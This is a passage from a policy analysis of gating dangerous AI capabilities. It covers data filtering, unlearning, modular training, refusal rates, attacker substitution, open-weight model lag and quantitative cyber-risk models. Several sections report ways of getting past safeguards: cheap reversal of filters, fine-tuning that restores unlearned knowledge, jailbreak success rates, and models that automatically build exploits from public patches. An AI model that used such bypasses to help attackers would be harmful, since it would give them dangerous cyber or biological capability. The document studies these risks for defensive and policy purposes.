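Researchers working on language models had earlier sounded more confident. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed material on dangerous biology. They found no loss of unrelated abilities, and the models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the subject, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training. In a University of Oxford (2025) announcement, Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, argued that a model that had never learned the material had nothing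 to build dangerous abilities on, even with further training.

That conclusion was too strong. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in those models would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. A safeguard can be ten times as durable as the alternatives and still be cheap to reverse. *Deep Ignorance* also reports that the filtered models could use dangerous information if someone included it in a request. The filter had removed the knowledge but not the general ability to read and apply information, which developers want to keep.

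Other experiments found smaller effects on the targeted capability. In Chen, Tucker and colleagues' *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Anthropic researchers removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a baseline of random guessing, so most of the measured capability remained. The model kept its beneficial abilities.

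### Unlearning and separate modules

Unlearning has a weaker record. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested MaxEnt, a method meant to make a finished model as uncertain as possible about a forbidden subject. The model's performance on the subject dropped sharply, but a small amount of further training restored most of it. An evaluator who tested only the released model would have thought the gate much stronger than it was. Maiwald and colleagues cite several other studies in which researchers restored unlearned capabilities with negligible compute.

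Roland and colleagues' own method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), keeps knowledge of different subjects separate from the start. It adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject and directs most of what the model learns about that subject into that module. The developer can then switch a module off for some users, or delete it before releasing the weights.

The researchers compare each model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 1 means the two perform equally well on a subject, and a score of 0.6 means the modified model does only as well as the ordinary one did after 60% of its training. In a test with children's stories sorted by topic, GRAM averaged 0.95 on topics it was supposed to keep and scored 0.61 on one it was supposed to lose. Models trained separately on filtered data scored 0.96 and 0.65. General performance was 0.94 with GRAM and 0.96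 with filtering.

The second test used an 800-million-parameter model and more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering at both keeping some subjects and removing others. It also resisted further training about as well, although the simulated attacker had little data. Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data or computing power could recover part of a removed capability, even in filtered models.

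GRAM has an advantage over filtering when developers do not know what all their data contain. Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the data and scored each method on the subjects it was supposed to remove. GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering 0.85, where lower is better. Filtering lets unlabelled material into the whole model, whereas GRAM still directs much of it into the right module.

Both methods worked better as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, in line with what Maiwald and colleagues found for the initial effect of filtering. Nobody has shown that the trend continues in much larger commercial models.

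GRAM could also make the missing factorial trial practical. A single training run with four modules gives 16 combinations, and testers could test each version on the same cyber range. Filtering would require a separate training run for each version.

### Refusals and filters on a service

A gate on an AI service usually lowers the chance that a request succeeds without removing the model's capability. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get past cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 on average to succeed with Astra, compared with 2.4 with Sol. In practice, attackers can learn from refusals, which lowers the number, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, which raises it. Either way, the step remains possible but takes more attempts and carries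 more risk.

The amount of legitimate use that gates block can change quickly too. SecureBio has begun regularly running its BioTIER test on released models. The test has 542 biology prompts, on topics ranging from those SecureBio thinks developers should restrict to those it thinks should be open to everyone. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most models' scores stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of benign prompts to 57%. If an analyst's budget were a limit on lost legitimate use, that model's gates would have used much less of it in November than in October.

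### The delay a gate adds

In the shortest-path model, dₖ is the extra cost to the attacker when the defender cuts link k. A person facing a gate can do the step without AI, get past the gate or use another model, and will choose whichever is cheapest. So

> dₖ = min(uₖ, rₖ, sₖ)

- uₖ is the uplift that AI gives on the step.
- rₖ is the cost of getting past the gate or restoring the capability.
- sₖ is the extra cost of using another model.

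Suppose AI saves an attacker 30 days on a step, getting past the gate takes 5 days, and switching to another model takes 10. The gate adds 5 days. Tripling the time needed to get past it would add only 5 more, because the attacker would switch models instead. A link is cut completely only if working without AI, getting past the gate and switching models would all take prohibitively long, and even the most durable of these gates seems unlikely to achieve that.

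Getting past a gate is also harder for some attackers than others. A specialist may find $80 of computing trivial, while a novice may not know how to begin. With an open-weight model, one capable person can restore a capability and share the result, so later attackers need almost no effort or money. When the model is offered as a service, each attacker has to get past the gate, and the developer can repair the gate after noticing a bypass.

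Withholding a specialised tool altogether may not work for long either. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. If they can, the effort needed to rebuild a tool limits the delay that restricting it can cause.

When two capabilities are closely related, the developer may be unable to gate one without the other. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible, by any method, to cleanly separate a dangerous capability from a useful one if the two overlap heavily. Finding software flaws is an obvious candidate for such overlap.

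Overlap can change which gates are best. In the earlier example with capabilities a, b and c, the best pair of gates was b and c, which raised the attacker's cost from 2 to 9. Suppose a and b depend on the same skill, so the developer has to gate both or neither. With a budget of two, it can gate a and b, which raises the attacker's cost to 5, or c alone, which leaves it at 2. Gating b and c now requires gating a too, which takes a budget of three. Before entering two capabilities as separate cuts, an analyst should therefore check that a developer can remove one and leave the other working, as Roland and colleagues did for their four subjects.

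## Substitution: what attackers do when a route is closed

How much a gate achieves depends partly on what attackers can switch to. Researchers have studied how terrorists and drug traffickers responded when governments closed routes they had used.

### Displacement outside AI

American airports began screening all passengers in January 1973, largely with metal detectors. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined the effect using quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988. It used vector autoregression, which models several series together and can therefore link a fall in one kind of attack to a rise in another. Hijackings fell sharply, but assassinations and other hostage-taking, such as kidnapping, increased. Fortifying American embassies similarly reduced attacks on the buildings but increased assassinations outside them.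 The study had no comparison group, and screening was not the only change. In February 1973, for instance, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers.

A cleaner natural experiment came in 1995, when the US government shut down two suppliers that had apparently provided more than half of the precursor chemicals used to make the country's methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) tracked the results in *The War on Drugs*, mainly using Californian records. The drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions dropped by 50%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest dropped by 55%. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests nearly recovered within eighteen. An evaluation that looked only at conditions two years after the shutdown might therefore have found no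 effect.

The best evidence on cocaine trafficking comes from a simulation by Magliocca and colleagues (2019), described in *Modeling Cocaine Traffickers and Counterdrug Interdiction Forces as a Complex Adaptive System*. Simulated traffickers choose routes through Central America, interdiction forces try to seize the shipments, and each side adjusts to the other. The simulated trade spread into new places in patterns that resembled the best available data on real shipments. Magliocca and colleagues conclude that the spread is a natural consequence of interdiction. The area that real traffickers used grew from about 2 million square miles in 1996 to 7 million in 2017. But data on smuggling are poor, and a simulation can match them for the wrong reasons.

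Displacement is full if attackers do as much harm by other routes as they would have done by the closed one, and partial if they do less. A temporary disruption ends when attackers restore the old route or find an equivalent. The methamphetamine case was a temporary disruption. Metal detectors seem to have caused partial displacement. Cocaine interdiction may have caused something closer to full displacement, although nobody knows how much more cocaine traffickers would have moved without it.

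The number of attacks can fall while the harm they do rises. Suppose a gate stops 100 frauds a month and 60 reappear by another route. If every fraud does the same damage, the gate has prevented 40% of the harm, but if the new frauds cost victims twice as much each, the harm has risen by 20%.

An attacker can switch to another AI model in minutes, whereas a trafficker has to find new boats, pilots and corrupt officials, so displacement could be much faster in AI. It could also last longer, because police can arrest a new chemical supplier but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

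### The available substitutes

Someone who cannot use a gated model can try another company's model, an open-weight model, or a weaker model with better software around it. They can also hire an expert or look things up.

Another company caught up with Mythos Preview within weeks. Riegler and colleagues cite UK government tests published on April 30, 2026, 23 days after Anthropic announced the restricted release. The other company's model scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. It also completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, in 2 of 10 attempts, while Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10. By June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

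These scores show that another company had the capability, but not that attackers could use it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Anthropic and OpenAI both require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Someone shut out by one company may therefore meet a similar gate at the other.

Better software can make up for a weaker model, at least on some tasks. Riegler and colleagues planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and used a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, to look for them. With all its supporting tools, the system found all nine in about four minutes on a consumer laptop. Without the hand-built parts, the model identified two of the flawed lines and could not trigger any of the flaws.

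That experiment's nine-out-of-nine result is weaker evidence for substitution than it appears, because the researchers had revised their tools five times against the same nine flaws and conventional software did nearly all the work. The model was credited with finding only one flaw, which another component had already found. Human expertise, stored in software, was the main replacement for the large model.

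Riegler and colleagues also cite AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for better ways to organise AI agents. Using an open-weight model, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, two of them critical. This is much stronger evidence because the target was real, but the search ran for seven days on 192 specialised chips. Few attackers could afford that, but attackers could reuse the resulting software if someone published it.

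Skilled people may not need a substitute for a gated model. Axios points out that researchers can already find many of the bugs that models like Mythos find, and that the models often cost more and are harder to get. Ordinary reference sources can also be enough. In the laboratory trial, participants with only the internet completed the core workflow about as often as those with AI. Gating a strong model therefore matters most for people who lack expertise and have no easily available model that is good enough.

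### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models deserve the closest attention because their developers lose control of them at release. Researchers usually measure an open-weight model's lag behind closed models as the time since a closed model first reached the same score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index of ability and found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind on December 3, 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, but an attacker can download the Chinese model instead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page estimates the overall lag at about three months in October 2025 and about four months in May 2026.

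The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) assessed GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | general ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |
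| Epoch AI | general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | a long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Barry | an index of cyber ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

In Raschka's figures, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after the first public closed model reached its level. The other 29 days are the time since then, in which no better open-weight model appeared. The 64-day figure is more relevant to a developer estimating how long a new gate will hold attackers back. It counts from public release, though, so a developer that first keeps a model private gains some extra time.

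The measured lag of open models behind closed ones also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 8 to 10 months on private ones and 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can train for public tests, so private ones may better indicate what attackers could do with a model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a public test of finding known flaws, and beat Fable 5. Z.ai had specifically trained the model on practice cyber tasks, so its score may overstate how close it is to the best closed models.

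Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones can go out of date when closed models suddenly improve. AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities had narrowed to 4–7 months, from 6–10 months for most of 2025, but warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that, like Mythos Preview, it was strong at building complete exploits without human help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in the debate, but Epoch AI's experiments also found that GLM-5.3 could build working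 attacks.

An open-weight model may also be cheaper to use than a closed one. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model made less progress, so its price isn't directly comparable. But on tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12. For those tasks, gating Opus would not raise an attacker's costs and might lead the attacker to switch to a cheaper model.

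Few open-weight models have safeguards that would slow an attacker. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

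Moonshot is an exception. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the removal. It still did better than its predecessor, so the gate slowed progress in hacking but didn't reverse it. Because of such gates, a model's lag in general ability can be a poor guide to its lag in hacking.

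### Does restricting one model buy anything?

Riegler and colleagues argue that restricting access to single models is necessary but not sufficient. They accept that it delays particular attacks on particular products, but they think it does much less against offensive capability in general, because that has already spread. They cite the rival model, AgentFlow and the quick reversal of the American export controls in June.

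The reversal is poor evidence that capability spreads. The government lifted the controls after its researchers tested the safeguards and judged them very strong, so the reversal shows only that this restriction was short-lived. The rival model shows that other leading companies can catch up quickly, but the company that built it could gate the capability too. GLM-5.3 is better evidence, because anyone could download it less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

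One objection is that withholding strong models still stops ordinary attackers, who lack the skill to build good tools around a weak one. Riegler and colleagues agree, but reply that policy is aimed at states and organised criminals, who have the skill. This reply is less convincing, because a gate that stops only beginners can still prevent a lot of harm. The most numerous attackers may well be less skilled, and safeguards against biological misuse often aim specifically at novices.

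In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal hacking economy, but that AI agents running privately could help with many tasks at once. If so, a model that is fairly good at everything would be an adequate substitute for an attacker, even if it couldn't match the best model at its most impressive skill. Gating one skill in the best model would then hardly matter.

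Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* treats the argument over restricting Mythos as settled by open-weight progress. That may be right for abilities that anyone can already download, but not necessarily for newer ones. GPT-6 Astra beat a simulated network on which GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed, and a gate on whatever capability made the difference could work until an open-weight model catches up. A developer with a lead can keep adding new gates as the old ones stop working.

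### What defenders gain from delay

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. The value of that time depends on how defenders use it.

Suppose a gate holds for three months and attackers would otherwise have caused ten serious breaches a month. The gate prevents about 30 breaches. If defenders close half of the openings in that time, it also prevents five a month afterwards, until those openings would have been closed anyway. If defenders do nothing, the breaches begin three months late, at ten a month.

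In Landolt and colleagues' game model, the best head start for defenders was roughly 168 days, or about five and a half months. Raschka's figures are well below that, AISI's range of four to seven months includes it, and Barry's six to seven months would be just enough. A developer may therefore want to give defenders longer than its competitors will allow.

Some evidence suggests that defenders do use the time. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. But defenders gain only from the flaws they fix, and they might have found some of these anyway. Mozilla's 271 fixes in Firefox are a smaller result but more direct evidence, because they count flaws that were fixed rather than just found.

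Open-source projects often publish a security fix before users receive it, and attackers can use that time to study the fix and learn about the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn these fixes into working attacks without human help. It did so for all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, using about $1,000 of computing for each. The researchers had spent over $100,000 setting up and testing the experiment. A similar effort against Google's Chrome browser failed.

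Ament and colleagues' result suggests that defenders benefit more from a head start if software makers deliver fixes quickly, though they make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall. A week between publishing a fix and delivering it is fairly safe while only defenders have a capable model, but it gives attackers an opportunity once they can download one. They recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome have moved to weekly updates, although GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

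In October 2026 a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures put security teams under heavy strain. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, guesses that patching has sped up and takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, but expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. This does not show how much worse October would have been without the head start. Comparing software that Glasswing partners had checked with similar software they had not checked would be more informative.

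The case for delay is also specific to computer security, where defenders can use the same capability to fix the weaknesses attackers would exploit. Delaying a biological capability by a few months would do less to prevent lasting harm unless someone used the time to improve detection, vaccines or the screening of DNA orders.

### When rivals' releases loosen a company's rules

A rival's release can make a gate nearly useless, and some companies have written this possibility into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards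 more protective than the rival's.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's term "marginal risk" for the idea behind this, meaning the risk that a company adds given what others do. It quotes similar concerns from OpenAI's competitors Anthropic, which calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind, which says that its framework will protect society effectively only if other relevant organisations offer similar protection.

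Small marginal risks can add up. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time with current models, and five companies in turn release models that each add two percentage points. Each company can truthfully say its own release made little difference, but the attack now succeeds 20% of the time.

Google DeepMind's threshold for cyber risk avoids this problem by comparing a model with a world without generative AI, so a rival's release does not reduce the measured risk. But that comparison overstates what one company's gate can achieve once similar models are available. A company could sensibly use the baseline without generative AI to judge how dangerous a capability is, and one that includes the models already available to decide whether gating it will help.

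The current baseline should be what attackers can actually obtain. Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Read literally, this would let it release weights that match the best closed model, even if that model is available only to vetted defenders. Such a release would not extend the frontier, but it would give attackers a capability they had lacked.

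Anthropic has a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. As Riegler and colleagues describe it, a jailbreak scores zero if a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result in a reasonable time without extra expert help. A developer could apply the same test to a gate before tightening or dropping it.

### One company's best gate and everyone's

Suppose companies X and Y both offer capability a, which lets attackers do 100 units of harm, and only X offers capability b, which lets them do 30. Either company can gate one capability, and attackers can switch freely between the two companies.

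| X gates | Y gates | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| a | nothing | 0 |
| b | nothing | 30 |
| b | a | 30 |
| a | a | 100 |

If X acts alone, its best gate is b, because attackers who can't get a from X will get it from Y. If the companies act together, both should gate a. An interdiction model that X built from only its own services would not include Y as a route, so it would recommend gating a in every case.

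A company acting alone should therefore look first at capabilities that nobody else offers. These tend to be its newest, and gating them helps less as others catch up. Capabilities that many companies offer may be more dangerous, but gating them usually requires an agreement.

Whether an agreement would last depends on what the companies want. If both care mainly about total harm, neither has a reason to leave, because dropping the gate on a would restore as much as 100 units of harm. If Y cares more about customers, it can drop its gate to attract the users X turns away, and X then has little reason to keep its gate. Anterola and colleagues describe this as a potential race to the bottom. They propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders could check, but companies could set stricter ones. Enforcing the minimums would require an oversight body that could audit companies and impose consequences.

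The weakest safeguard among comparable models matters most. In a January 2026 experiment by Riegler and colleagues, a group of small AI models made 225 attempts on each of two larger models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, to get harmful material. One of the researchers judged the responses and found usable harmful content in 45.8% of the attempts on GPT-4o and in none of those on Claude. These are one person's judgements and both models are now old, but an attacker with access to both would have needed about two attempts on average, and making Claude stricter would not have stopped them.

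Agreement among closed developers would not be enough either, since attackers could still wait for open weights. Two Chinese developers have taken some precautions. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, and Moonshot filtered its training data. AsiaOne reported that in October China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find vulnerabilities, in a draft that was still open for comment. If such rules covered open weights, they could lengthen the time before attackers can get gated capabilities from open models, which limits how long every other developer's gates are useful.

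## Data: what the models would need and what expert estimates supply

An interdiction model of AI misuse would need far more information than a list of capabilities. In the table below, "measured" inputs come from observation or testing, though often only in a simulation. "Estimated" inputs are expert judgements. "Secret" inputs are held by companies, governments or criminals who don't publish them. For "missing" inputs, nobody seems to have good figures.

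| Input | Status | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in an attack | Measured for past cyberattacks, estimated for most other harms | Investigators' records, catalogues of techniques |
| Alternative routes | Measured if attackers have used them, otherwise missing | Maps of observed intrusions |
| Attacker types and goals | Estimated | Categories of skill, rough counts of groups |
| Cost or chance of success at each step without AI | Estimated, partly secret | Expert surveys, breach records, very little on failed attempts |
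| Cost or chance of success at each step with AI | Measured in simulations and a few trials, otherwise estimated | Simulated networks, laboratory trials with novices |
| Effect of each gate by itself | Measured in tests, secret for most live services | Refusal rates, the cost of undoing data filtering |
| Effect of several gates together | Missing | No trial that withholds capabilities singly and in combination |
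| Substitutes | Measured for test scores, missing for attackers' choices | Estimates of how far open-weight models lag |
| Harm from a successful attack | Estimated | Damage surveys for cybercrime |
| Cost to legitimate users | Mostly missing, partly secret | Refusal rates on harmless requests, companies' own logs |

Some of these inputs need to be much more accurate than others. Brown and Cox (2011) point out in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that information has no value if it cannot change a decision. In the earlier example with capabilities a, b and c, gating b and c leaves the attacker only a route with a cost of 9. That pair remains the best as long as this route costs more than 5, so an analyst choosing a pair doesn't need to know whether its true cost is 8 or 12. The overlooked route discussed earlier, with a cost of 4, would matter much more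 because it would make a second gate pointless. An analyst could therefore start with rough guesses and collect better data only where a plausible change would alter the recommended gates.

### SaferAI's cyber models

The nonprofit SaferAI has made one of the first systematic attempts to supply numbers of this kind. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, argue that a model of risk can reveal bottlenecks. If one AI capability opens up a whole pathway, or several, developers can concentrate their safeguards on it. In December 2025 the same team published an application to cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cover nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each scenario they calculate

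> expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of success at each step, with steps taken from the tactics in the ATT&CK catalogue. The researchers first estimated every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help, mostly using data from before criminals had widely adopted AI. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model able to solve particular tasks from two public tests, one made up of 40 hacking puzzles and the other of 40 real software vulnerabilities. With these expert estimates, an analyst can turn a new model's test results into an estimate of risk without surveying experts again.

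The human estimates came from a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, discuss their answers and then answer again. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The study covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, because even that required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. Each set included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two.

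The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. Some answers were odd. For one factor, an expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting value. Another expert gave the same estimate for every task, from the easiest to the hardest. With only nine experts, one such answer can noticeably change an average.

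For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which has both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts' chances of success were within 6% of the human ones on average and within 15% at most. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times higher. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from an AI model that could solve a harder task, although the researchers had told them that it could also solve all the easier ones.

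The AI models of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected damage fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. Part of the decrease was probably an artefact, because the starting estimates often had a long tail of extreme values, while the simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges. For example, a starting estimate with a 90% chance of $1 million in damage and a 10% chance of $100 million averages $10.9 million. If a simulated expert then puts the damage with AI at between $1 million and $3 million, AI seems to have made attacks much less harmful, but the expert may have just left out the extreme case.

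Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think the results can still help with relative comparisons, such as which risks to deal with first. Ranking gates is a relative comparison, but the results do not give a consistent ranking. Three of the 14 tactics seem to gain most from AI overall, yet in some scenarios AI lowers the estimated chance of success at one of those three.

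### A ranking without alternative routes

SaferAI's models can always produce a ranked list for a single scenario because they calculate risk as a product, in which each step contributes its own multiple. This same property limits the list's usefulness. Suppose AI raises the chance of success at one step from 0.5 to 0.6 and at another from 0.1 to 0.3. A perfect gate on the first step divides the risk by 1.2, and one on the second divides it by 3, whether or not the other gate is in place. If every gate costs the same and affects a single step, the developer can start with the largest multiple. Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to measure how much each factor adds to the risk. Because they apply the method to the logarithm of the risk, each factor's share depends only on its own multiple.

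The earlier example with a, b and c had no such list because the attacker could change routes. SaferAI's models leave out most of these route changes. Murray and colleagues considered attack trees, which show many possible routes through a network. They decided against them because no single network is typical of all victims, data on specific networks are scarce, and a full tree might require an impossible number of expert estimates. Their models therefore follow a single path with at most 14 parts.

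Some steps contain alternative techniques, and Murray and colleagues distinguish between cases where the attacker can try all of them and cases where the attacker can try only one. The benefit of blocking a technique depends on which case applies. Suppose two techniques work 50% and 40% of the time, independently of each other. An attacker who can try both succeeds 70% of the time, and blocking the better one reduces this to 40%. An attacker who can try only one would pick the better one, so the same block reduces success only from 50% to 40%.

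The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. A single factor would not be enough for choosing gates, because a developer needs to know how that chance differs between capabilities.

### Multipliers for different kinds of release

In their July 2026 paper on common safety thresholds, Anterola and colleagues extend SaferAI's method to include access. They estimate the harm that a publicly available AI model would enable, then multiply it by a figure for each way of releasing the model.

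| Release | Multiplier for the least skilled attackers | Multiplier for the most capable states |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 |
| Public service | 1 | 1 |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Inside the company only | about 0 | about 0 |

Vetting seems to work less well against states, because their agents can pose as legitimate users, but the multipliers are the researchers' own assumptions and have no source. Anterola and colleagues describe them as targets for auditors to test. An auditor could measure many of their components, including how often identity checks accept an impostor, how often jailbreaks succeed and how often criminals take over a genuine account. None of the components covers an attacker who switches to another company's model, so the multipliers may overstate what a real gate achieves.

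The harm estimates are also weak. Anterola and colleagues start with global cybercrime damage of $500 billion a year (90% confidence interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion) and divide it among ten pathways. On these assumptions, a publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year, about 73% of it through simple, high-volume crime such as phishing. As the researchers acknowledge, that large share follows from how they divided the total, so it is not independent evidence that a developer should gate help with phishing before help with sophisticated intrusions.

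Anterola and colleagues' figures for one type of intrusion show how unreliable a product of step estimates can be. Multiplying the estimated chances of success for each phase gives 8.4% for the whole intrusion. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues treat these as two estimates of the same quantity, leave the sevenfold difference unexplained, and use the 60% figure in their harm totals. They took the phase estimates from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, which has different bottlenecks. Varying the two most important phases moves the product only between about 5% and 12%, so they cannot account for the gap.

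Across the whole range of damage estimates, public release of a model this capable would add more than $1 billion of harm a year, the amount Anterola and colleagues use as a reference point. Restricting it to vetted users would reduce the added harm to about $0.32 billion, but that result depends on multipliers nobody has measured. The method applies one multiplier to a whole AI model, so it can help a developer decide how widely to release the model but not which capability to withhold.

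### Why there is no number for biology

When Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support a numerical estimate. Analysts of cyberattacks can check their estimates against breach records or simulated attacks and correct them, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how much harm they do. Experts can judge how likely a hypothetical person would be to complete a step, but there is no record of attacks to check their answers against.

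Several organisations have used expert judgement in this way. According to Anterola and colleagues, no published exercise yet covers the entire pathway, estimates each step separately, compares the result with an explicit baseline without AI, and is accepted across the AI companies. A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, is working on the problem, and SaferAI is leading the risk modelling.

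The structure of the pathway is uncertain, as well as the numbers. Anterola and colleagues think some stages have several substitutes, so treating each stage as one step would understate the risk. Suppose a stage has three independent alternatives, each with a 20% chance of success, and an attacker can try them all. The chance of getting through is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and blocking one alternative reduces it only to 36%. An analyst who knew of only one alternative would enter 20% and expect blocking it to reduce the chance to zero.

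Tests of AI models do not cover the pathway evenly either. Leading models already score near the maximum on some knowledge tests, while some of the practical stages have hardly any accepted tests. Developers who ranked capabilities by measured uplift would probably favour gates on whatever is easiest to test. Difficult practical stages limit the benefit of better knowledge, but Anterola and colleagues warn that this protection could weaken as AI design tools and laboratory automation improve, so an estimate of it would need regular updating.

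### Fixed probabilities for attackers who choose

Using expert probabilities for deliberate attacks is controversial. The US Department of Homeland Security completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006, and an independent committee reviewed it. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reports that mathematical and statistical mistakes had corrupted the results and that the models were far more detailed than the data could support. The committee also objected that the assessment did not treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries.

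In passages that Brown and Cox quote, Ezell and colleagues (2010) defend the use of probabilities and argue that expected losses are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They say that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, so judging what a terrorist will do is not fundamentally different from judging whether a machine will fail or a natural disaster will strike.

Brown and Cox reply that attackers can do research before they act. In their example, a terrorist must choose between attack A, which has a 30% chance of success, and attack B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one of the attacks to 100,000, or split its resources and reduce the deaths from either to 200,000. An analyst using fixed probabilities would predict attack B and put everything into defending against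 it.

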